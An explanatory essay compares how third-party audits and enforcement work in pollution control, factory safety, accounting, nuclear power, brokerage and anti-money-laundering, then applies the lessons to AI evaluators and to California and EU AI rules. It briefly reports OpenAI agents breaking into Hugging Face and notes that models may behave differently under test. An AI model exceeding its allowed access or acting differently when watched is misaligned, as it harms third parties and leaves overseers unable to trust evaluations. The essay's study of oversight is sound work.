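In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

The factory chose and paid the auditor. The court had tried to limit this conflict of interest. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

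Judging by the price of audits, these safeguards had probably failed. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, with all the samples and laboratory tests, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow up the reports.

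Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random for a new system, which applied to the audits of 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
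- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also carried out backchecks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and other particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 73 per cent of these plants just below the legal limit (at 75 to 100 per cent of it) and only 7 per cent above it. The backchecks found 19 per cent just below the limit and 59 per cent above it.

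The table gives the share of readings above the legal limit for all pollutants together, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates for that season.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Backchecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported about a third as many violations as the backchecks found, and under the new one about 86 per cent as many. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

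The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at 408 plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of breaking the rules.

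The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10 per cent of cases. It did so in more than 70 per cent of cases when a plant was at more than ten times the limit.

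### Why the whole package mattered

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the companies they inspect neither choose nor pay them and someone checks their work. The researchers picked the plants at random, so a selection effect cannot explain the result. But the experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received all four together and the sample was too small to test each one separately.

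The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped when the bonus started. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor assigned at random will still skip the samples if the fee does not cover them. Without backchecks, an auditor paid a higher fee can invent the readings and keep the extra money. And if plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even with occasional backchecks. A government that copied only the random assignment could not count on the same improvement.

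The experiment also cannot show whether honest reports would have reduced pollution without a regulator to act on them. All the plants faced the same regulator, which had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten of them the previous year. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the backchecks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

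### Which factory auditors record violations

Many clothing, toy and electronics brands pay auditing companies to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, carried out by one large company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors looked for the same kinds of violation everywhere, including child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. Some factories are much worse than others, so the study compared different audits of the same factory.

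The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. This effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, possibly because brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid probably had less opportunity to choose a lenient auditor than a plant in Gujarat did.

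Auditors also recorded 4 per cent fewer violations when somebody on the team had inspected the factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that this is because returning auditors tend to look for the problems they already know about, and may become friendly with the managers. Better-trained teams recorded more violations, about one more for every seven additional training courses. All-female and mixed teams recorded more than all-male teams, perhaps because female workers, who are common in these factories, talk more openly to women. Auditors found slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

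Unlike the Gujarat researchers, Short and colleagues had no second set of inspectors to show how many violations there really were. A team that records more violations may be more observant, or it may write down minor problems that another team would ignore. The company also did not assign auditors at random, though it said it chose them mostly by language and availability.

Short and colleagues recommend that brands insist on different auditors from one visit to the next. That may help, but Gujarat's old system limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and auditors still filed false reports. Rotation does little good if the company can replace one lenient auditor with another.

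### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety.

According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, an official investigation found that the building had no fire alarms and that both second-floor exits were permanently locked. Grids covered the windows, and an illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

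The cause of the fire is still disputed. The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted two men whom a lower court had sentenced to death for starting it. But the cause matters little to the question about the audit, because workers could not use the locked exits however the fire began.

Social Accountability International wrote the standard, and a related organisation accredited the companies that certified factories. One of these, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate without ever visiting the factory. It had subcontracted the inspection to another firm, RI&CA, which was not accredited. Clean Clothes Campaign says RI&CA had an unusually high approval rate in Pakistan.

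After the fire, the organisations behind the standard said that RINA was solely responsible for decisions at the factory. RINA stood by its positive audit and blamed the government for failing to follow up on inspections. The standard's owner later banned subcontracting in Pakistan. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, RINA refused to sign a mediation agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits. The campaign helped bring the complaint against RINA, so its account is not neutral, but the organisations behind the standard confirmed that RINA had issued the certificate, in a statement reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*.

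The inspectors may have seen a safer factory than the one people worked in. Survivors said managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors about working conditions. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors came. If he is right, the managers knew about the visits in advance.

The German retailer KiK, the factory's main customer, had also ordered checks. In a statement in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK said an independent company had audited the factory four times, until no fire safety problems were left. The last audit was in December 2011, nine months before the fire. So inspectors can pass a dangerous building even when a customer arranges the audit.

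The disaster shows how several organisations can handle a factory's certificate without any of them making sure that the exits open, but a single case cannot show how often auditors certify unsafe factories.

### Inspecting the auditors

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a larger and more permanent counterpart to the backchecks in Gujarat. It registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects samples of their work, and can fine them or bar them from auditing. Public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

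Some foreign governments have kept the PCAOB's inspectors out. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. But other differences between countries that admit the inspectors and countries that refuse them could explain some of the gap.

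Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB inspections improve the quality of internal control audits?*, found that when inspectors identified more deficiencies in a firm's audits of financial controls, its auditors became more likely to issue an adverse opinion on the controls at clients whose accounts contained errors. This suggests that inspection can make auditors stricter even when their clients still pay them.

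Inspections of auditors work less well if the auditors know which files the inspectors will open. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included misusing stolen PCAOB information. Former PCAOB employees had given the firm confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, and KPMG staff went back over the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, knew that somebody would repeat a fifth of their readings but not which ones.

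The PCAOB's power to bar firms from auditing also matters, and Brundage and colleagues want their proposed overseer of AI auditors to have a similar power. Without it, the overseer could still publish criticism, but an AI company might be happy to keep hiring an evaluator known for missing problems.

### Who chooses, pays and admits AI evaluators

An AI company can influence its evaluators without paying them, because they need its permission to see anything that is not public. METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models, shows how this can work.

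After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that OpenAI gave METR free credits for its models, and that the investigators used about $400,000 worth. They used a model from the same family as the agents that took part in the attack.

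METR could not pay salaries with these credits, so they gave it less of a financial motive than a fee would have. But without them, METR would have had to raise the money or do a smaller investigation. The choice of model was a separate risk, because a model might overlook a closely related model's behaviour or wrongly rate it as acceptable. There is no evidence that this happened here.

METR has depended on free credits in other work too. In March 2026 thieves stole one of its access keys and over three weeks used about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given METR, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR has not named the developer.

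Future access may matter more to an evaluator than money. In October, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would want to keep working with them, according to CalMatters. An AI evaluator who upsets a developer might not get access to its next model, much as an auditor in Gujarat who reported too many violations could lose a customer. Saurous described a reason to soften findings that applies even to an evaluator who charges nothing, though he did not say that METR had done so.

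Companies also influence what evaluators publish. OpenAI was able to redact the Hugging Face report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. Without that statement, readers couldn't tell whether the missing material mattered, but they still have to take the investigators' word for it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had similar control over an earlier METR report on the danger of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside a company. METR tested their internal models and gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public one. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditor sent the full report to the regulator as well as the plant.

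Public money removes some of these pressures. UK AISI, the British testing institute, does not need AI companies as paying customers, but it does need access to their models. A Bloomberg column in Mint points out that the institute's relationships with the companies are voluntary and it has no power to police them. A company that disliked a report could share less next time. The institute's staff have also signed strict non-disclosure agreements, so they may be unable to tell the public about a danger they find.

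UK AISI has the money to look for problems. According to Mint, it has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year. The credits from METR's six-day investigation would cost 4 per cent of that, not counting salaries. An institute with so little money must either test less or rely on companies for free computing and technical help, and that reliance makes it harder to criticise them.

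An honest, well-funded evaluator can still reach the wrong conclusion, because a model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Records can also be misleading. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined in the Hugging Face case were spoofed.

### Having the state assign evaluators

California may reduce the companies' control over who evaluates them. Its legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, that requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. According to CalMatters, recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November would let the state revoke the licences of evaluators that are not independent or competent enough. Under the recommendations, the state would also consider assigning evaluators to companies, as Anthropic's proposed law would allow the federal government to do.

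State assignment would directly address the pressure Saurous described, because an evaluator would no longer need to please a company to get its next job. But assignment was only one of the four changes in Gujarat. The recommendations, as CalMatters describes them, do not mention a central fund to pay evaluators, and they include a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, so companies would apparently still pay their evaluators. The state could limit the resulting influence by setting the fee in advance and collecting it from the company whatever the evaluator found.

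Backchecks would be harder to apply to AI evaluations. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of a model and catch a first evaluator who had skipped tests or misreported the results, but would miss a danger that neither had thought to test for. This was less of a problem in Gujarat, where the rules listed the pollutants and two competent people could measure them in the same way.

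An overseer could instead make a secret change and see whether the inspector reports it, an idea Duflo and colleagues take from economic theory. For AI, the overseer could hide a known dangerous behaviour in a copy of a model and ask several evaluators to examine it. The results would show which evaluators were good at finding problems, and the state could award licences or bonuses accordingly. An evaluator might still do worse at finding dangers that nobody had planted.

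Another difficulty is that few organisations are qualified to examine a frontier AI company. In Gujarat, by contrast, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and they offered more audits than the new system needed. If officials had only three or four evaluators to choose from, they might hesitate to revoke the licence of a poor one.

The state would also have to decide how long an evaluator should stay with one company. Short and colleagues' results slightly favour frequent changes, since returning auditors recorded 4 per cent fewer violations. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complicated fields where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works. An evaluator could easily need months to understand how an AI company trains and tests its models, so a longer assignment might be worth a small loss of strictness.

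These measures don't help if a company keeps its assigned evaluator out. In the Gujarat experiment, about 30 per cent of plants filed no audit in a given year, even though the state could close them for it, and the new system did not clearly change that share. Some of these plants had shut down or claimed to be exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants also failed to file. A state that assigns evaluators to AI companies would therefore also need the legal power to make the companies admit them and hand over the models and records they request.

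## What happens when a company fails the check

Four bodies outside AI handle a failed check in very different ways, as the table shows.

| Body | Who learns of a failure | Who can act on it | What failure can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | The company's chief executive, its peers, the industry's insurer | INPO, the insurer, the federal regulator | Standing among peers, insurance, in the end the right to run the plant |
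| FINRA, the US brokers' regulator | FINRA, the federal regulator, anyone who looks up a broker | FINRA, with the federal regulator above it | A fine, a suspension or a ban from the industry |
| Bangladesh Accord, for clothing factories | Brands, unions, workers, the public | Brands, whose contract obliges them to act | All orders from the brands that signed |
| Financial Action Task Force, for countries | Governments, banks, the public | Foreign banks, investors and governments | Foreign money and easy access to banks |

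### Private grades for nuclear plants

INPO sends 15 to 20 people to each American nuclear plant about every two years. They watch staff at work and test operators in a simulator, then rate the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the chief executive hears the rating in private at the end of the visit, and both sides must keep the evaluation report confidential.

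In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained why executives cared about a grade the public would never see. A serious accident at one plant would turn people against all of them. Federal law also makes every reactor owner help pay if the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance. The owners of good plants therefore had reason to put pressure on the owners of bad ones. At a yearly meeting, INPO showed the chief executives how their plants compared, so a poor grade embarrassed an executive in front of the people he most wanted to impress.

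If embarrassment fails, INPO's chief executive approaches the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. The last step is to suspend the company's membership. INPO had never suspended a member by 2007, but it wrote that doing so would make it harder for the company to get insurance. Although INPO's reports are confidential, the industry's mutual insurer, NEIL, can read them at INPO's office and looks for anything that affects whether a plant is insurable.

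In Rees's account, INPO's influence depended partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years, but its pressure was not enough. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and in 1988 the company's president resigned and its chief executive retired early.

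Plants perform much better than they did in the early 1980s, when a typical one produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, INPO reported, the median plant produced more than 91 per cent and most had no such shutdowns. Radiation doses and workplace accidents had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

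It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it from the start, so there are no non-members to compare. The industry's trade group, NEI, credits the power companies and the NRC as well as INPO in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). Financial incentives also mattered. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and almost half of the country's reactors passed to companies that earned more when their plants ran more. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) linked deregulation and the mergers that followed to a 10 per cent rise in operating performance. INPO inspected all these plants before and after the change, so its inspections alone cannot explain that rise.

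INPO still publishes no grades for individual plants. Its head of industry strategy, Jeff Place, said in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that just under 70 per cent of the plants it monitors need only its lowest level of attention, and that it wants to raise that share to 90 per cent by 2030. INPO defines the categories itself and its board consists of power company chief executives, so outsiders have to trust the figure.

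One part of INPO's work looks more like a mixed council. A separate accrediting board decides whether each plant's training programmes are good enough, and can put them on probation or withdraw their accreditation. Five members sit on each case, and at least three must come from outside the power companies. The NRC nominates some of the candidates for the board and checks every year that the accreditation process meets the NRC's training rule. Place told Gallier that accreditation is the only part of INPO's work directly tied to federal regulation.

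INPO's best-known failure came at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure water. The corrosion had continued for years, through several rounds of inspection.

The NRC had missed the hole too. It had wanted plants of this type to check for cracks by the end of 2001, but let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had made that decision largely to limit the cost to the plant's owner, FirstEnergy.

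The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost the owner about $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity, far more than the regulator's $5.45 million fine. In the formula for when compliance pays, the loss from getting caught was huge, but the chance that an inspector would notice was too low. INPO afterwards blamed a weak safety culture and told every American plant to study the case. INPO says all of them carried out its recommendations, but that claim rests on its own checks.

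### Bans for stockbrokers

FINRA can directly fine or suspend a member firm or an individual broker, or bar them from the industry. Almost every firm that trades securities for the American public must belong to it. Members can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then to a federal court. Anyone can look up a broker's record on a free website called BrokerCheck.

These powers did not stop FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), from failing badly in the early 1990s. The dealers it regulated made money on the gap between their buying and selling prices for a share. At the time, prices moved in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as three-eighths. This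 kept the gap at a quarter of a dollar or more, and was hard to explain unless the dealers had an understanding with one another.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz showed in a companion paper that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft shares suddenly began to use odd eighths, and the gap between their buying and selling prices fell by nearly half. Publicity changed their practice within a day, before anyone had punished them, although they must also have expected lawsuits.

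In 1996 the SEC reported that the NASD had known about the dealers' pricing habits for years and had not acted. It found that the dealers had too much influence over their regulator, which had been lax in enforcing several of its rules, including one requiring dealers to honour their quoted prices. The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. The NASD also separated its regulatory arm from the running of the stock market.

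The case supports FINRA's model only when the SEC oversees it. Academics found the problem, the press publicised it and a government agency forced the regulator to change. If members of SAFA, the planned AI industry body, gained the same kind of influence, nobody would have the SEC's authority to investigate it.

Discipline can also lose its effect after a company applies it. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used BrokerCheck records to follow every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year.

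Financial advisers who lost their jobs over misconduct tended to move to firms where more of the other advisers had records too. Misconduct was more common in counties with older and less educated populations, so Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who do not check records. The records were public throughout, but publishing a failure does not help customers who never look. The study counts only reported misconduct, and it cannot show how much worse advisers would behave without FINRA. It does show that losing a job is a weaker penalty if a competitor will offer the adviser another one.

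FINRA has since tried to make hiring such people more expensive. A rule that took effect in 2022 lets it require a firm with far more misconduct than its peers to set aside money that the firm cannot freely withdraw.

### Lost orders for clothing factories

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It eventually covered about 200 brands and 1,600 factories. Its steering committee had equal numbers of seats for brands and unions, and a chair from the International Labour Organization.

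The contract bound the brands rather than the factories. Engineers inspected each building and published what they found, along with deadlines for repairs. The brands had to make sure the factory could afford the work. If its owner still refused, the factory received a series of warnings, and then all 200 brands in the Accord had to stop buying from it. This put the factory in serious trouble, whereas it might have been able to replace a single customer.

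A brand that broke its promises also faced a penalty, because the unions could take it to binding arbitration. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands for failing to get their suppliers' factories repaired on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

The first inspections found more than 80,000 hazards. By 2020 factories had repaired more than 90 per cent of them, although many finished years after their original deadlines. By then the Accord had cut off well over 100 factories. These are the Accord's own figures, but its inspectors returned to check the repairs and published reports on each factory. Outsiders could therefore dispute a false claim more easily than they could dispute one of INPO's grades.

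The repairs covered only the dangers on the list. The Accord did not inspect boilers in July 2017, when one exploded at Multifabs, a factory in the Accord, and killed 13 people.

A group of mostly North American brands, including Walmart and Gap, formed a separate body, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Companies ran it, unions had no equal say in its decisions, and its commitments were legally weaker. Yet it also cut off factories that would not repair their buildings, nearly 180 by the time it closed in 2018, and reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of repairs. This suggests that the threat of losing orders did more to get buildings repaired than the unions' right to arbitration. The arbitration clause might still have kept brands in the Accord when repairs became expensive. The Alliance's members might also have done less if they had not expected people to compare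 it with the Accord.

Some of the recorded repairs might have happened anyway after such a disaster. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) uses national labour surveys to compare garment workers with workers in other industries, before and after the collapse. Working conditions improved more in the garment industry. But in the same period the government raised the industry's minimum wage and brands became more reluctant to use small subcontractors, so the study measures the combined effect of all these changes.

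In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Laura Boudreau reports an experiment with the Alliance that isolated the effect of enforcement by buyers. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees that include workers, but many factories ignored the law or had committees that did very little. In the experiment, 29 buyers agreed to enforce the law at a randomly chosen half of 84 supplier factories for most of a year. The chosen factories complied more fully, and objective measures of safety improved slightly. Wages, employment and productivity did not fall.

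The benefits were greatest at factories that already had good managers. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Buyers had the same power over both groups, so some factories seem to have been unable to make work safer even under pressure. This supports Chayes and Chayes' view that some violators need help as well as threats. An AI developer with a weak security team might likewise respond to the threat of a lost contract by forming a committee and keeping minutes, without improving its security.

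### A public list of countries

Members of the Financial Action Task Force send experts to examine one another's laws against money laundering and terrorist financing. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a public "grey list" and agrees to a plan with deadlines for fixing them. The Task Force asks governments to take measures against countries on a much shorter "black list", which includes Iran and North Korea.

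A grey-listed country can lose a lot of money when foreign banks become wary of it. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after a country was grey-listed. The estimate could be too high, because countries often have other troubles around the time they are listed, and statistical controls may not account for all of them. Even half that fall would be a severe penalty from a body that only publishes a list.

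Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries brought their laws on terrorist financing up to the Task Force's standard faster than unlisted ones. The Task Force has listed more than 100 countries and territories and has removed most of them after reforms. Pakistan spent more than four years on the list and had to complete 34 actions before it came off in October 2022. During that time, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. Pakistan had tolerated him for years, so foreign pressure apparently changed what the country did in at least one important case.

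The Task Force's own review in 2022 found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But of the 120 countries whose results it had assessed, 97 per cent were only low to moderate at getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. Even costly penalties can therefore improve laws much more than the practices those laws are meant to change. A government can pass a law in months, but getting thousands of bank employees to ask awkward questions takes much longer and is harder for outsiders to inspect.

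The lists can also do harm. Banks that want to avoid risk have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms that had done nothing wrong.

### What an AI company risks in December 2026

INPO, FINRA, the Accord and the Task Force each work alongside someone who controls something the inspected party needs, such as insurance, a licence, orders or foreign banking. An AI company needs permission to sell, large customers, computing power and investors. Under most of the rules that now apply to it, it risks losing few of these.

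California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53 (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its own framework can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case. If a company expects to be penalised for one violation in five, a $1 million penalty costs it an average of $200,000 per violation. That would not persuade it to carry out the $50 million testing programme from the earlier example of the compliance formula.

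The law also limits who learns of a failure. Developers report incidents through a confidential portal run by the state's emergency services office, and the California Legislature exempted the reports from the public records law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the law sets a high bar for which incidents companies must report. In September, Governor Newsom asked for proposals to widen the definition of these incidents to cover losses of control such as the Hugging Face break-in, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

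SB 813, one of two further laws Newsom signed on 9 September, sets up the state's scheme for designating outside assessors, but no developer has to hire one. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law does not make an audit a condition of developing or running an AI system, and does not create liability solely for failing to meet a standard. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

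SB 813 requires an assessor to report each year to the state and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but not on what it found at a particular company. Someone who reads only these reports might never learn that a company had failed.

The penalties in SB 813 apply mostly to assessors. The agency must set up procedures for suspending or ending an assessor's designation over false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. Companies may pay assessors at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. These rules should make audits more trustworthy, but they give companies little reason to seek an audit.

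Courts provide an indirect incentive. If an AI system causes harm and somebody sues, SB 813 makes the fact that an audit took place relevant to the case, though not conclusive. A company that had passed an audit could use it in its defence. Under an earlier version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model had a certificate, unless the victim could show otherwise. A model that no longer met the requirements would have lost its certificate. That would have given companies something valuable to lose, but made it harder for victims to win compensation when a certificate was wrong. Without the presumption, a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to commission an audit, since a victim could try to use a bad result against it.

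Illinois goes further in one respect by requiring an outside check. Under SB 315, companies must carry out their own safety frameworks, and a third party must report every year on whether they do, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. These reports could reveal that a company is not following its policy, but they are less useful when the policy is weak, because a company that promised little can pass easily. A Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, which would give companies less control over what the evaluators look at.

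The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

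For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Even with a one-in-five chance of paying it, the company would expect to lose $300 million, far more than the testing programme would cost. This assumes the Commission would impose the maximum. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, and companies will learn from the first few cases how seriously to take them. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, which makes it a weaker tool against accidents during a company's own testing in California.

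The White House Accord is voluntary, so a company that misses one of its deadlines faces no penalty under the Accord itself.

A public promise can still have legal consequences under other laws. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and that its promises about safety were deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI says it has investigated the incident openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found.

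The fines in the case look small. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said the break-in was one of 80 known incidents. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, although it could count them differently. An order to build secure test environments and monitoring systems would matter far more, and so could the loss of profits. But a court works too slowly to stop a dangerous test that is already running. Bonta filed the suit four months after the break-in, and he still has to prove his case.

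### California's recommendations

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the 85-page report behind Newsom's November recommendations, proposes much harsher consequences for companies that fail. Its recommendations are not law, and the state cannot currently order the shutdowns it describes.

California would make baseline standards and independent testing compulsory, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed assessors would turn the standards into test procedures and give state regulators their unredacted findings. This could matter as much as the shutdown power, because under these recommendations a regulator would see everything the assessor found. OpenAI, by contrast, could redact METR's report on the Hugging Face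 break-in before anyone else read it.

The state could revoke an assessor's licence and might also choose its clients, so the assessor would have more to fear from the state than from an annoyed client. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and 24 hours if a catastrophe seemed imminent.

The emergency power applies when a company cannot or will not contain a dangerous model. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Their order would take effect at once, and the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the mildest measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what had happened.

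These limits partly address the worry that officials could use such a power against a company they disliked. They would also make shutdowns rare, so the threat of one could do little to make a company run its ordinary tests properly. The unredacted reports and the compulsory standards would do more to achieve that, especially if the legislature set fines higher than the cost of complying.

Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, CalMatters reports. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, but that statement does not endorse every recommendation.

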